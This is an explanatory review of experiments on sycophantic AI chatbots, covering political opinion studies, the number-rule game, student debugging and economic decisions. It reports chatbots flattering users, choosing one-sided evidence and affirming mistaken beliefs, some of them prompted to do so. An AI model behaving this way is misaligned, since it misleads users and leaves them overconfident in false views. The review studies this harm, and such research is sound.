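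People have no reason to discount one-sided facts if they think the source is impartial. If they know that a lobbyist picked the facts, they will discount them, because a lobbyist can find three facts for almost any position. In the example above, the jump from 60% to 84% is reasonable only for a person who believes that the chatbot would have mentioned the other side.

People called the challenging chatbots highly biased but still became less extreme and less certain after talking to them. Seeming biased may weaken a chatbot's influence, but it doesn't remove it, so validated users might have changed their opinions even if they had noticed the slant.

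Participants also consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them over the challenging ones. Rathje and colleagues warn that this preference, combined with people's failure to notice the chatbots' slant, could create AI "echo chambers". Their experiments found evidence of both in brief chats. The preference is harder to interpret because the alternative was a chatbot that argued back, so some participants may have been avoiding an argument more than seeking agreement.

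### Studies that found no difference

Two later results seem to contradict the earlier findings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people gained about the same amount of confidence from each of four quite different chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a validating AI did not inflate people's self-ratings.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss social media moderation, the four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to a default model, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, or one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the four models (p = 0.298).

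The small sample is one good reason not to read this result as evidence of no effect. With about 50 people per chatbot, a simple comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.56 or larger. Each person discussed three topics, which lowers that threshold somewhat, but the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues could still detect much smaller effects than this one could.

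The comparison group is another limitation. The default model in this study already sided with users in 72% to 80% of answers on tests of agreement, where 50% would be neutral, so the sycophantic versions had limited room to differ from it. The study also had no group that chatted about an unrelated subject. All four chatbots may have raised people's confidence, or people may feel surer after spending a few minutes putting their opinion into words.

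Opinions moved away from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three. Confidence fell in 14% of its discussions, compared with 4% of those with the default model. The difference in confidence was significant when these two chatbots were compared directly, but the test across all four narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). These results are consistent with what Rathje and colleagues found for challenging chatbots. They provide no evidence that extra flattery strengthens opinions more than the default model does.

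The choice of topics explains less. People probably hold opinions about a four-day workweek less firmly than opinions about guns. Less firmly held opinions should be easier to change, so Naveed and Fain should have found larger effects.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked about certainty in all their AI conditions, so their results show more clearly how the choice of comparison group matters. People who talked to the validating AI felt more certain of their perspective than people who talked to the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. A neutral AI discusses the same dilemma, and laying out the options may help people make up their minds. A chat about cats offers no such help, so comparing against it should make validation look more powerful.

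A separate single-chat study by the same team slightly complicates this. Its 391 participants rated the validating AI higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about their next steps (d = 0.39). But they were rating what the chatbot had provided, and people can credit a chatbot with giving them confidence even if they are no surer of their view than they would have been after a neutral chat.

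The lack of a clear rise in self-ratings is unlikely to be due to a small sample. In the three-week study, the validated group rated themselves only 0.06 standard deviations higher against the average person than the neutral group did (p = 0.263). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17, which excludes even a conventionally small effect (0.2). When participants compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was 0.11 (p = 0.080), so a slight effect on this comparison remains possible.

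Topic and timing may better explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues chose subjects in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Twelve conversations about one's own questionable decisions are unlikely to make a person feel smarter than others, even if the chatbot approves of every decision. Agreement about healthcare policy is a more direct compliment to a person's intelligence. The self-ratings in the three-week study also came from a survey at the end, whereas Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations. A rise in self-regard that lasts for an afternoon would show up only in the second kind of study.

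## Does validation stop people from finding out that they are wrong?

Some tasks, unlike political opinions, have a known answer, so researchers can check whether people who talk to a validating AI stay wrong for longer. The few such experiments suggest that people do, at least when they tell the AI their guess and it supplies evidence that fits the guess. The AI's choice of evidence seems to matter more than its praise.

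### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain how validation could stop people from finding out that they are wrong, even if they reason perfectly and without vanity or wishful thinking. A user tells the chatbot about a hunch, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. The user takes these examples for independent evidence, although a different hunch would have produced different examples.

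Take a hidden rule about triples of numbers. Suppose the true rule allows 100 triples, and a narrower rule allows only 10 of those 100. A user who thinks the two rules equally likely tells the chatbot the narrow one, and the chatbot answers with a triple that fits it. If somebody were drawing triples at random, this one would come up 1 time in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 time in 100 under the broad rule. The user therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by ten:

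(1/10) / (1/100) = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 91%. A second fitting triple makes the odds 100 to 1, or 99%, so after two examples the user has gone from undecided to nearly certain of a false rule. If the chatbot had drawn from all 100 triples, the first one would have had a 90% chance of refuting the narrow rule.

As with the one-sided facts about gun laws, the user mistook selected evidence for a fair sample. Someone who knew that the chatbot always picks a triple to fit the stated rule would learn nothing from the triple, because it would be equally likely to appear whichever rule was true.

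The general argument uses Bayes' rule. The user has seen some initial data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They state one hypothesis, h*, and each hypothesis is stated as often as its probability implies. When a new example d₁ arrives, the user updates:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased source draws d₁ from the true process. After enough draws, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to that process. A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | h*) instead. Batista and Griffiths average the updated belief over all the hypotheses users might state and all the examples they might then receive, and get back the belief the users started with:

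average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Examples from a sycophantic source can't change a rational person's beliefs on average. The user's own mix of beliefs determines how often they expect to see each example. The source takes its hypotheses from that same mix, so across many users the examples turn up exactly as often as the users expected.

In the number example, the average belief can stay the same while individual users become more certain. Of 200 undecided users, 100 state the narrow rule and 100 the broad one. After one example, all 100 who stated the narrow rule are 91% sure of it. Of the 100 who stated the broad rule, 90 see a triple that rules out the narrow one, and 10 happen to see a triple that fits it and also become 91% sure of it. Now 110 users are 91% sure of the narrow rule and 90 have ruled it out, so the average belief in it is still 50%. With an unbiased source, about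 180 of the 200 would have dropped the narrow rule by then.

Assuming that people state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs makes the chatbot look less harmful. If people instead always state their favorite guess, their average belief moves towards the guess most of them already favor. When that guess is wrong, the group ends up further from the truth than it began.

A chatbot can always make up a triple that fits, but to do the same with facts about vaccines, it would have to invent them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that can only choose among true facts. In each round, a simulated user voices one of two opposing claims. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim, and mentions the one that better supports what the user just said.

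With these settings, a user who voices the false claim receives a misleading fact 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% if the chatbot picks a fact at random. Misleading facts make the user surer of the false claim, so the user voices it more often and receives more of them. If the chatbot always chooses this way, misleading facts become more common than other facts once the user is about 71% sure of the false claim. Three misleading facts in a row are enough to take an undecided user past that point.

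Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The truthful but selective chatbot left more users at least 99% sure of the falsehood than an impartial one did, even when it selected facts to validate the user in only a tenth of its replies. Simulated users who allowed for the possibility of sycophancy were misled less often, but some still came to believe the falsehood. The simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, who don't compute odds and can look things up elsewhere. It does show that removing false statements from a chatbot's replies would not be enough to stop it from misleading users.

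### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

To test the argument on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6, told them the numbers followed a hidden rule, and let them test their guesses by proposing other triples of numbers. Most people proposed triples that fit their existing guess, so they never learned that the real rule was broader. In the new version, an AI supplied the triples.

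The 557 participants, recruited online, played a "rule discovery game" with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the triple 2-4-6, wrote down a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did the same after receiving a second triple and again after a third. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. "Even numbers increasing by 2" counted as wrong because it is too narrow, and "any three numbers" because it is too broad.

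The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five chatbots. The last column shows the average change in confidence, in points, from the first rating to the last.

| Chatbot | Triples it supplied | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Broke the participant's guess but obeyed the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
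| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to praise and agree | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
| Confirming | Fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model | No instruction about triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For the guess "increases by 2", the confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and the disconfirming one 2-8-14.

The clearest result is in the confidence ratings, which rose with the confirming chatbot and fell with the disconfirming one, a large gap of 30 points (d = 1.04). The gap was almost as large among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. All of these people were wrong at the end, but those who used the disconfirming chatbot were more aware that they might be wrong.

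Participants rated their confidence in their current guess, so a fall in confidence doesn't show that they had come to doubt their first guess. Many had probably replaced it with a new one that they trusted less. Either way, people who saw random triples mostly failed to find the rule, but they became far less sure of their answers, which is a large part of finding out that one is wrong.

The evidence that confirmation keeps people from the right answer is weaker. As predicted, users of the confirming chatbot found the rule less often than users of the disconfirming one, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.143; 95% interval from 14.5 points in the predicted direction to 2.9 in the other). Users of the default model also found the rule less often than users of the disconfirming chatbot. That difference was significant on a preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.043),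 but the two-sided interval just includes zero.

Only the random triples produced a big improvement. People who received them found the rule five times as often as users of the default model, and the interval for the difference was 13 to 34 percentage points. The comparison was exploratory because the researchers had not listed it among their predictions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

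Random triples helped more than triples chosen to contradict the participant, and the example above suggests a reason. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" and then sees 2-8-14 can move to "increases in equal steps", which is still wrong. A random triple such as 48-6-30 shows that the numbers don't have to rise or change in equal steps. If this is what happened, people benefited more from seeing a fair sample of what the rule allows than from disagreement alone. That fits the Bayesian argument, in which the user's progress depends on where the examples come from and not on whether they please the user.

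However, the researchers could supply a fair sample only because they knew the rule. A chatbot asked about a rash or a failing business has no such sample to draw on. The 29.5% figure therefore shows how much participants could have learned from two more triples, not how much a less sycophantic product would teach them. The disconfirming chatbot's lead of about 8 points over the default model is probably closer to what a developer could achieve, though that chatbot's prompt also relied on knowing the rule.

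The share of participants who gave no final confidence rating also differed between groups, ranging from 1.8% with the confirming chatbot to 16.1% with random triples. People who found the random triples baffling may have given up, which would inflate that group's success rate. But this can't explain the whole result. If 16% of the random group had dropped out before giving a final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the success rate would still have been about 25%.

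Batista and Griffiths also report that the default model and the confirming chatbot were statistically equivalent. This means little for discovery rates, because they treated any gap smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalence, and the gap they count as evidence against the default model is only 8.2 points. The claim is stronger for confidence, where the two groups differed by only 4 points on a 100-point scale. However, the experiment tested only one model in one game. A participant who states a guess and waits for another triple may seem to be asking for a check of that guess, and a model that follows instructions well could supply a fitting example for that reason alone.

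### Fitting examples or praise?

The agreeable chatbot came closest to flattery. It was prompted to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically and to make them feel intelligent, but the prompt left the choice of triples open. Its users found the rule twice as often as users of the default model (11.8% against 5.9%), whereas they should have done worse if praise kept people from finding the rule. But with roughly 100 people in each group, the gap could easily be chance.

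The choice of triples mattered much more. Of the people who got triples from the confirming chatbot, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got them from the fixed list. The instructions for these two chatbots differed in how to pick triples, not in how much to praise. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar result for political opinions, where one-sided facts rather than validation accounted for the change in certainty.

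Neither result rules out an effect of praise. The agreeable chatbot chose its own triples, and they may have been more varied than the default model's, which would have hidden any harm from the flattery. As in the political experiments, no group heard praise for its guess and then saw evidence against it.

A chatbot can also repeat people's errors back to them without flattering them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. On average, people's first rankings contained about two wrong items, meaning items that the experts had left out. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, the chatbot's recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items. The larger the share of a person's errors that reappeared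 in the advice, the worse their final ranking was.

This part of the study was correlational, because the researchers did not control which errors the chatbot repeated. People who argued hard for their mistakes may have led the chatbot to repeat more of them and also kept more of them at the end. Koyuturk and colleagues add that a language model may reuse items simply because they already appear in the conversation. Whether the model is agreeing or merely repeating, the user gets advice that looks like a second opinion but is partly their own.

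### Students debugging with a chatbot that agrees

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested people on work they might really take to a chatbot, unlike the artificial task of finding a hidden number rule. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates two short programs, each of which trained a machine-learning model badly. One model was meant to predict who earns a high income and the other which wines are good. Each program contained four planted errors, such as unbalanced data or measurements on very different scales. Each student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, in varying order, with 10 to 15 minutes for each.

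Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A hidden second model, which had the solutions, read each of the student's messages and sent the chatbot a list of what the student seemed to believe and where they were mistaken. The less sycophantic chatbot had no special instructions for using the list and tended to correct the mistakes. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, to offer solutions in line with them, and never to hint at a better answer.

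The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1 score, which rises as a model detects more true cases and raises fewer false alarms. On their scale, 0% is the broken program and 100% is a version with all four errors fixed. Students improved their program by 49.3% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and by 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). The 4.8% improvement was not significantly different from zero.

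The size of this gap is uncertain because the study had only 24 students. The reported test implies a 95% interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points. Results also varied widely between students, especially with the sycophantic chatbot (standard deviation of 63 points). The direction of the gap is fairly certain, because each student worked with both chatbots, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

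To find out where the gap came from, Bo and colleagues classified every question, reply and change to the code. A similar share of the ideas that students brought to each chatbot were mistaken, and students acted on the two chatbots' advice about equally often. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent significantly more of their time carrying out bad advice. One student asked about an irrelevant fix, received code for it, and spent several rounds trying to get that code to run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

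The students also rated their confidence in 12 true or false statements about the program before and after each session. Their confidence in mistaken beliefs fell with the less sycophantic chatbot but did not change significantly with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot had much effect on their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The number of correct beliefs at the end did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so correction mainly changed how strongly students held their beliefs. The effect was much smaller among students who used AI often, but this is weak evidence because the two groups being compared had only 24 students between them.

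Correcting people doesn't always change their minds. One student was convinced that a model with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means memorizing its training data instead of learning general patterns. The less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly that this was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later rated that chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

### What the students noticed

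After both sessions, the researchers asked the students whether the two chatbots had differed. Half noticed nothing. Another five mentioned differences such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and only seven described a difference related to agreement. The students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability. Some noticed that one session went worse but blamed themselves. One thought the poor result came from asking irrelevant questions.

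The students still rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they correctly believed that they had improved their program more with it. But they rarely connected how well the work had gone with how much the chatbot agreed with them. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to get to know a chatbot, and several students could name differences once the interviewer pressed them.

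### When agreement does harm

The gap in the debugging study was large partly because the less sycophantic chatbot was better informed than most people's tutors. It worked from a list of the student's mistakes, drawn up by a model that had the answers. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have artificially amplified the effect. As in the quarrels, the gap between the two chatbots combines the harm from validation with the benefit from correction. We can't tell how large each part was because no student used an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

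An ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen in between. Naveed and Fain tested how their chatbots answered factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing a different, often false, answer. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the default model 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Someone who keeps pushing a false answer therefore has a fair chance of getting a default model to agree.

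The harm also depends on whether people reveal their own guess when they ask. In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that their two chatbots behaved much alike when students made open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because these gave the sycophantic chatbot no belief to affirm. They therefore encouraged students in the main study to start from their own hypotheses. Participants in the number game likewise had to state a guess before every new triple. Both experiments therefore show what can happen when people reveal their guess first, which many do.

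Sycophantic chatbots do not make people do worse on every task. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They got feedback from one of the four chatbots at least twice and then revised their drafts. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the chatbots. All four were also instructed to comment on things such as clarity, grammar and missing points, so even the strongly sycophantic one may have given usable advice. The writers also had no false theory about their emails that a chatbot could confirm. In the economic tasks of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, AI advice on average made people's answers more accurate where a correct answer existed, even though the default model was measurably sycophantic.

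## Does validating advice distort the choices people make?

On average, a short chat with a validating AI does not push people's choices further in the direction they already favored. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University found that an ordinary chatbot moved people slightly away from their first inclination, even though most of its arguments supported it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this moderating effect but did not move people's choices further apart than they were without a chat. It did make people on opposite sides surer of their own direction. The experiment covered 30 mostly economic decisions with small stakes, so its results may not apply to decisions people are more personally invested in.

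### Thirty decisions and a stated leaning

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults online. The sample roughly matched the population in gender and race but was a little younger and better educated. Each person faced ten tasks, drawn at random from 30. They might estimate a tax bill, split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or decide how many tedious counting jobs to take on for 25 cents each. The researchers adapted the tasks from those in an earlier economics paper, leaving out only one, so they had little room to pick decisions that would favor a particular result. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect real payments, because the researchers carried out one randomly selected decision per person.

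In one task, the dictator game, participants have $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double the amount sent, but there is a 10% chance that the stranger never gets it. After reading the rules and answering two comprehension questions, participants said whether they were leaning toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The software then assigned them to no chat, a chat with the baseline chatbot, or a chat with the more sycophantic one. Afterwards they made their final choice and rated their confidence in it. Everyone went through each of the three conditions three or four times, on different tasks.

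Participants stated their leaning before the assignment, so the chat could not have influenced it. The researchers could then compare people with the same leaning who did and did not have a chat.

Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, also assigned at random, with a hidden prompt to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic chatbot's prompt had one extra sentence, an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Participants got a ready-made opening message that included their leaning, and 86% sent it unchanged, so the chatbots nearly always had this information. A typical chat lasted three minutes.

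### Measuring whether people move apart

Conlon and Schwardmann measure divergence, the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Chatting made choices diverge if the gap is wider after a chat than without one, and converge if it is narrower.

Here is an example from the dictator game, with invented numbers. Without a chat, people who leaned toward sending a substantial amount send $1.70 on average, and people who leaned toward sending little send $0.80. With a chat, the averages are $1.60 and $0.90. The effect of the chat on the gap is:

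(1.60 − 0.90) − (1.70 − 0.80) = −$0.20

To compare choices made in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divide each choice by the standard deviation of that task's choices among people who had no chat. If that standard deviation is $0.90 here, the change of −$0.20 is −0.20 / 0.90, or −0.22 standard deviations. If the two camps are the same size, the average amount sent stays at $1.25 and doesn't show the change, as with support for gun control.

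### A slanted adviser that narrowed the gap

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options in the 30 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument with users whose leaning the argument supported than with users who leaned the other way. Research assistants also marked 160 of the conversations. Claude's marks matched theirs 79% of the time, compared with 73% between the assistants.

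Two published transcripts from the counting task illustrate this slant. In one, the user leaned toward taking on more jobs. The baseline chatbot replied that this could increase their earnings but warned them not to overcommit, because repetitive work tends to feel longer than expected. The user settled on 10 of a possible 20 jobs. In the other, the user leaned toward fewer jobs, and the more sycophantic chatbot said this was sensible and never mentioned the money they would give up.

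The baseline chats narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth of the gap without a chat. People who leaned toward the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people without a chat, and people who leaned toward the lower option chose 0.10 higher.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.34). The difference between the two chatbots was significant (p < 0.001), so people did respond to the additional sycophancy. The interval for the more sycophantic chatbot runs from a narrowing of 0.11 to a widening of 0.04, so if it drove people's choices apart on average, the effect was very small.

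That average combines two models that behaved differently. When prompted to be more sycophantic, the older GPT-4o still narrowed the gap, by about 0.09 standard deviations. GPT-5.2 widened it by 0.03, which could easily be chance, but the difference between the models was significant (p = 0.015). Without the extra instruction, GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap at least as much as GPT-4o did. The newer model may be better at following instructions, including an instruction to take the user's side. If so, the null result for the more sycophantic prompt depends partly on the older model.

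### Results by type of task

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the narrowing was significant at the 10% level. The gap widened significantly in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). With 30 tests, chance alone should produce one or two significant results in each direction, so the coffee result needs no special explanation, but ten significant narrowings are far more than chance would produce.

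Conlon and Schwardmann also preregistered comparisons between types of task. Negative numbers in the table mean the baseline chatbot brought the two camps closer.

| Type of task | Change in gap, these tasks | Change in gap, all other tasks | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a correct answer | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.54 |
| Moral or social | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| Depends on what others do | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.88 |
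| Complex | −0.15 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| Financial | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.83 |
| Involves risk | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.40 |

The figures in this table are smaller than 0.22 because the researchers changed the measure for three tasks with only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying them. For those tasks, they used people's certainty that one option was right instead of the choice people made. Nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating does cooperate, so almost any effect of a chat on their choices will look like convergence. With the certainty measure, the overall narrowing falls to about 0.13 standard deviations, which is probably the safer estimate.

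None of the differences between types of task is significant, and the paper concludes that choices converge in moral and non-moral tasks alike. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for moral tasks. Their 95% interval runs from −0.21 to +0.07, so the chatbot may have brought people's choices closer together about as much as in other tasks, or pushed them slightly apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the estimate for moral tasks is a widening of 0.08, and its interval also includes zero.

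One result from the moral tasks suggests that validation can push people further in the direction they already lean. After a chat with the more sycophantic AI, participants who leaned toward the higher option, which was the more generous or honest one in most of these tasks, went 0.14 standard deviations further in that direction than similar people who had no chat (p < 0.01). Participants who leaned the other way did not become significantly more selfish. This is one of many subgroup results, so it could be a fluke. If it holds up, the harm from validation depends on what the user was already inclined to do, since validation can also encourage someone to send a stranger more money.

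### Better answers and more confidence

Seven of the tasks have a correct answer, so the researchers could check whether people who changed their answers also became more accurate. Errors on these tasks were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the baseline AI than without a chat (p < 0.05). After a chat with the more sycophantic AI, they were 0.04 standard deviations smaller, which was not a significant reduction. The difference between the two chatbots was not clearly significant either (p = 0.09).

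One of the seven tasks shows how better information can bring people together. There are two bags of marbles. In the red bag 60% of the marbles are red, and in the blue bag 40% are. Somebody has picked one of the bags, with the blue bag twice as likely as the red one, and has drawn a red marble from it. How likely is it that the marble came from the red bag? The odds of the red bag start at 1 to 2, and the red marble multiplies them by 0.6/0.4:

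(1/2) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 are a probability of about 43%. People who notice only the color of the marble will answer 60%, and people who notice only that the blue bag was likelier will answer 33%. If a chatbot mentions the fact each person overlooked, both groups should end up near 43%. This closes the 27-point gap and improves both answers, even if the chatbot also praises each person's reasoning.

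The other 23 tasks have no such check. If someone who dislikes risk talks to a chatbot and then moves money from savings into stocks, the group's choices converge, but that person may have been better off with the first plan. For these tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on people's own certainty. After the baseline chat, participants were more certain that their choice was best for them, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The researchers take this as a sign that people found the advice informative.

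The results for the more sycophantic chatbot count against that reading. In the tasks without a correct answer, it raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations, significantly more than the baseline chatbot did, even though it presented a more one-sided case. Certainty can evidently rise because a chatbot keeps telling people they are right, so it is poor evidence that they chose well. The gain in accuracy on the seven objective tasks is much better evidence, but those tasks made up less than a quarter of the experiment.

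The researchers also asked participants how certain they were that the best choice lay above a threshold, which was sending $1.50 in the dictator game. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot increased polarization by 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.01), while the baseline chatbot did not. Participants became surer of the side they already leaned toward, whether giving or keeping the money, but the amounts they sent hardly changed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a similar pattern for political opinions, where a validating chatbot raised certainty more than extremity.

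### What 249 researchers expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result. They recruited the researchers through the mailing lists of three academic societies, for experimental economics, the psychology of judgment, and human-computer interaction. The survey defined sycophancy and described the experiment's design and all 30 tasks. Respondents then used a slider to predict how a chat with an AI similar to ChatGPT would change the gap between the two camps, assuming the AI was sycophantic.

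Most respondents (82.3%) predicted that choices would diverge, with similar answers from senior and junior researchers and from economists and computer scientists. Only 10% predicted convergence as strong as even the experiment's more cautious estimate of 0.13 standard deviations. Just six people correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of the others who expected convergence thought flattery would backfire and make people reconsider.

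The experts were wrong about the direction, but most of them did not expect a large effect. The 110 respondents who also made predictions for individual tasks expected an average widening of 0.08 standard deviations. The survey's wording may also have influenced them. It defined sycophancy before asking about its effects, which drew attention to flattery, and respondents may have given less thought to how much a chatbot can teach someone about tax brackets.

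### Subtracting the expected slant

Conlon and Schwardmann model how a slanted adviser can bring people together. In their model, users know that chatbots tend to side with them, so they subtract the slant they expect, much as an employer discounts top grades from a school that gives them to everyone. Only slant beyond what users expect can mislead them.

In the model, the AI has an honest estimate s of the best answer. It adds a slant β to the estimate when it talks to a user who leans up and subtracts the same amount when it talks to a user who leans down. Users expect a slant of b and remove it from what they hear. They then combine the result with their own view, giving the advice a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is larger when users are unsure of their own view, when the AI's information is precise, and when its slant is predictable. If the users' views were originally a distance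 G apart, the advice changes that distance by:

w × [2(β − b) − G]

Suppose two people forecast what $100 in a stock index fund will be worth in three years, one of the 30 tasks. The optimist predicts $140 and the pessimist $100, so G is $40. The AI's honest estimate is $120, and both people give its advice a weight of 0.2. The forecasts, the estimate and the weight are invented.

| AI's slant | Slant users expect | What the AI tells the optimist and the pessimist | Their final forecasts | Gap |
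|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $130 and $110 | $136 and $104 | $32 |
| $10 | $0 | $130 and $110 | $138 and $102 | $36 |
| $30 | $10 | $150 and $90 | $140 and $100 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $160 and $80 | $142 and $98 | $44 |

In the first row, both users subtract $10, recover the honest estimate of $120 and move toward it. The optimist's new forecast is 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 120 = $136. In the third row, the AI slants its advice by $20 more than they expect. After subtracting the usual $10, each is left with the forecast they already held, so the gap stays at $40. This resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot. In the last row, the slant is larger still, and their forecasts move apart.

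The naive users in the second row subtract nothing, but they still converge. The AI tells the optimist $130, which is slanted up from its honest $120 but still below the optimist's own $140. Naive users move closer together as long as the slant is less than half the distance between them. The experiment's main result therefore doesn't show that people discount sycophancy, because it could also have occurred if they believed the chatbot and it was only moderately slanted.

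*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's own guess. Users who discounted those examples would avoid false confidence but still learn nothing about the rule. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message contains the AI's honest estimate. The baseline chatbot was closer to this second kind of adviser, since 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning.

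### Do people really discount?

The best evidence for discounting comes from experienced users, who have had more chances to learn how much chatbots flatter. Among people who use AI at least weekly, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among those who use it less (p = 0.02). However, weekly users also found the conversations more useful. They may have given the advice more weight, which would produce the same pattern without any discounting.

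Two other results count against discounting. About 30% of participants named sycophancy as a downside of AI, so they should have discounted the most, but their choices converged about as much as other people's (0.22 against 0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.89). People who discount should also give less weight to arguments on their own side than to arguments against it. In the baseline chats, each additional supporting argument was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing argument with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. If anything, supporting arguments counted for more (p = 0.09). This comparison is correlational, and users who had already firmly decided may have drawn more support from the chatbot.

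There is better evidence for a simpler explanation, that people converged because the chatbot gave them useful information. The gap was narrower in baseline chats that contained more checkable facts. In tasks with a correct answer, the gap was much narrower when the chatbot's messages included that answer. These patterns are correlational too, but they are consistent with the gain in accuracy, which comes from a randomized comparison.

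Conlon and Schwardmann also tested several rival explanations:

- Flattery might backfire, either because it annoys people or because they see through it. In that case, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, and it produced less.
- A chat might simply give people more time to think. But the more sycophantic chats were just as long and brought about almost no convergence, and longer baseline chats did not go with more convergence than shorter ones.
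- A chat might make choices more random. Random errors by people near the end of a scale mostly move them toward the middle, which looks like convergence. This probably explains part of the effect in the three tasks with two options, but more randomness would have made answers less accurate, and they became more accurate.
- The baseline chatbot might seem critical to people who had just talked to the more sycophantic one. The effect should then have grown over the ten tasks as more people met both, and it did not change significantly.

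Of the three features that the researchers scored, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far apart people ended up, followed by agreement with the user and then flattery. Across both chatbots, flattery had no clear relationship with people's choices once the researchers accounted for the other two features. This fits the earlier results on political opinions and number rules.

### How far the result reaches

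The chats were short, with replies of about two sentences, and each dealt with a new decision. A user who discusses the same plan every evening for a month would hear many more arguments for it.

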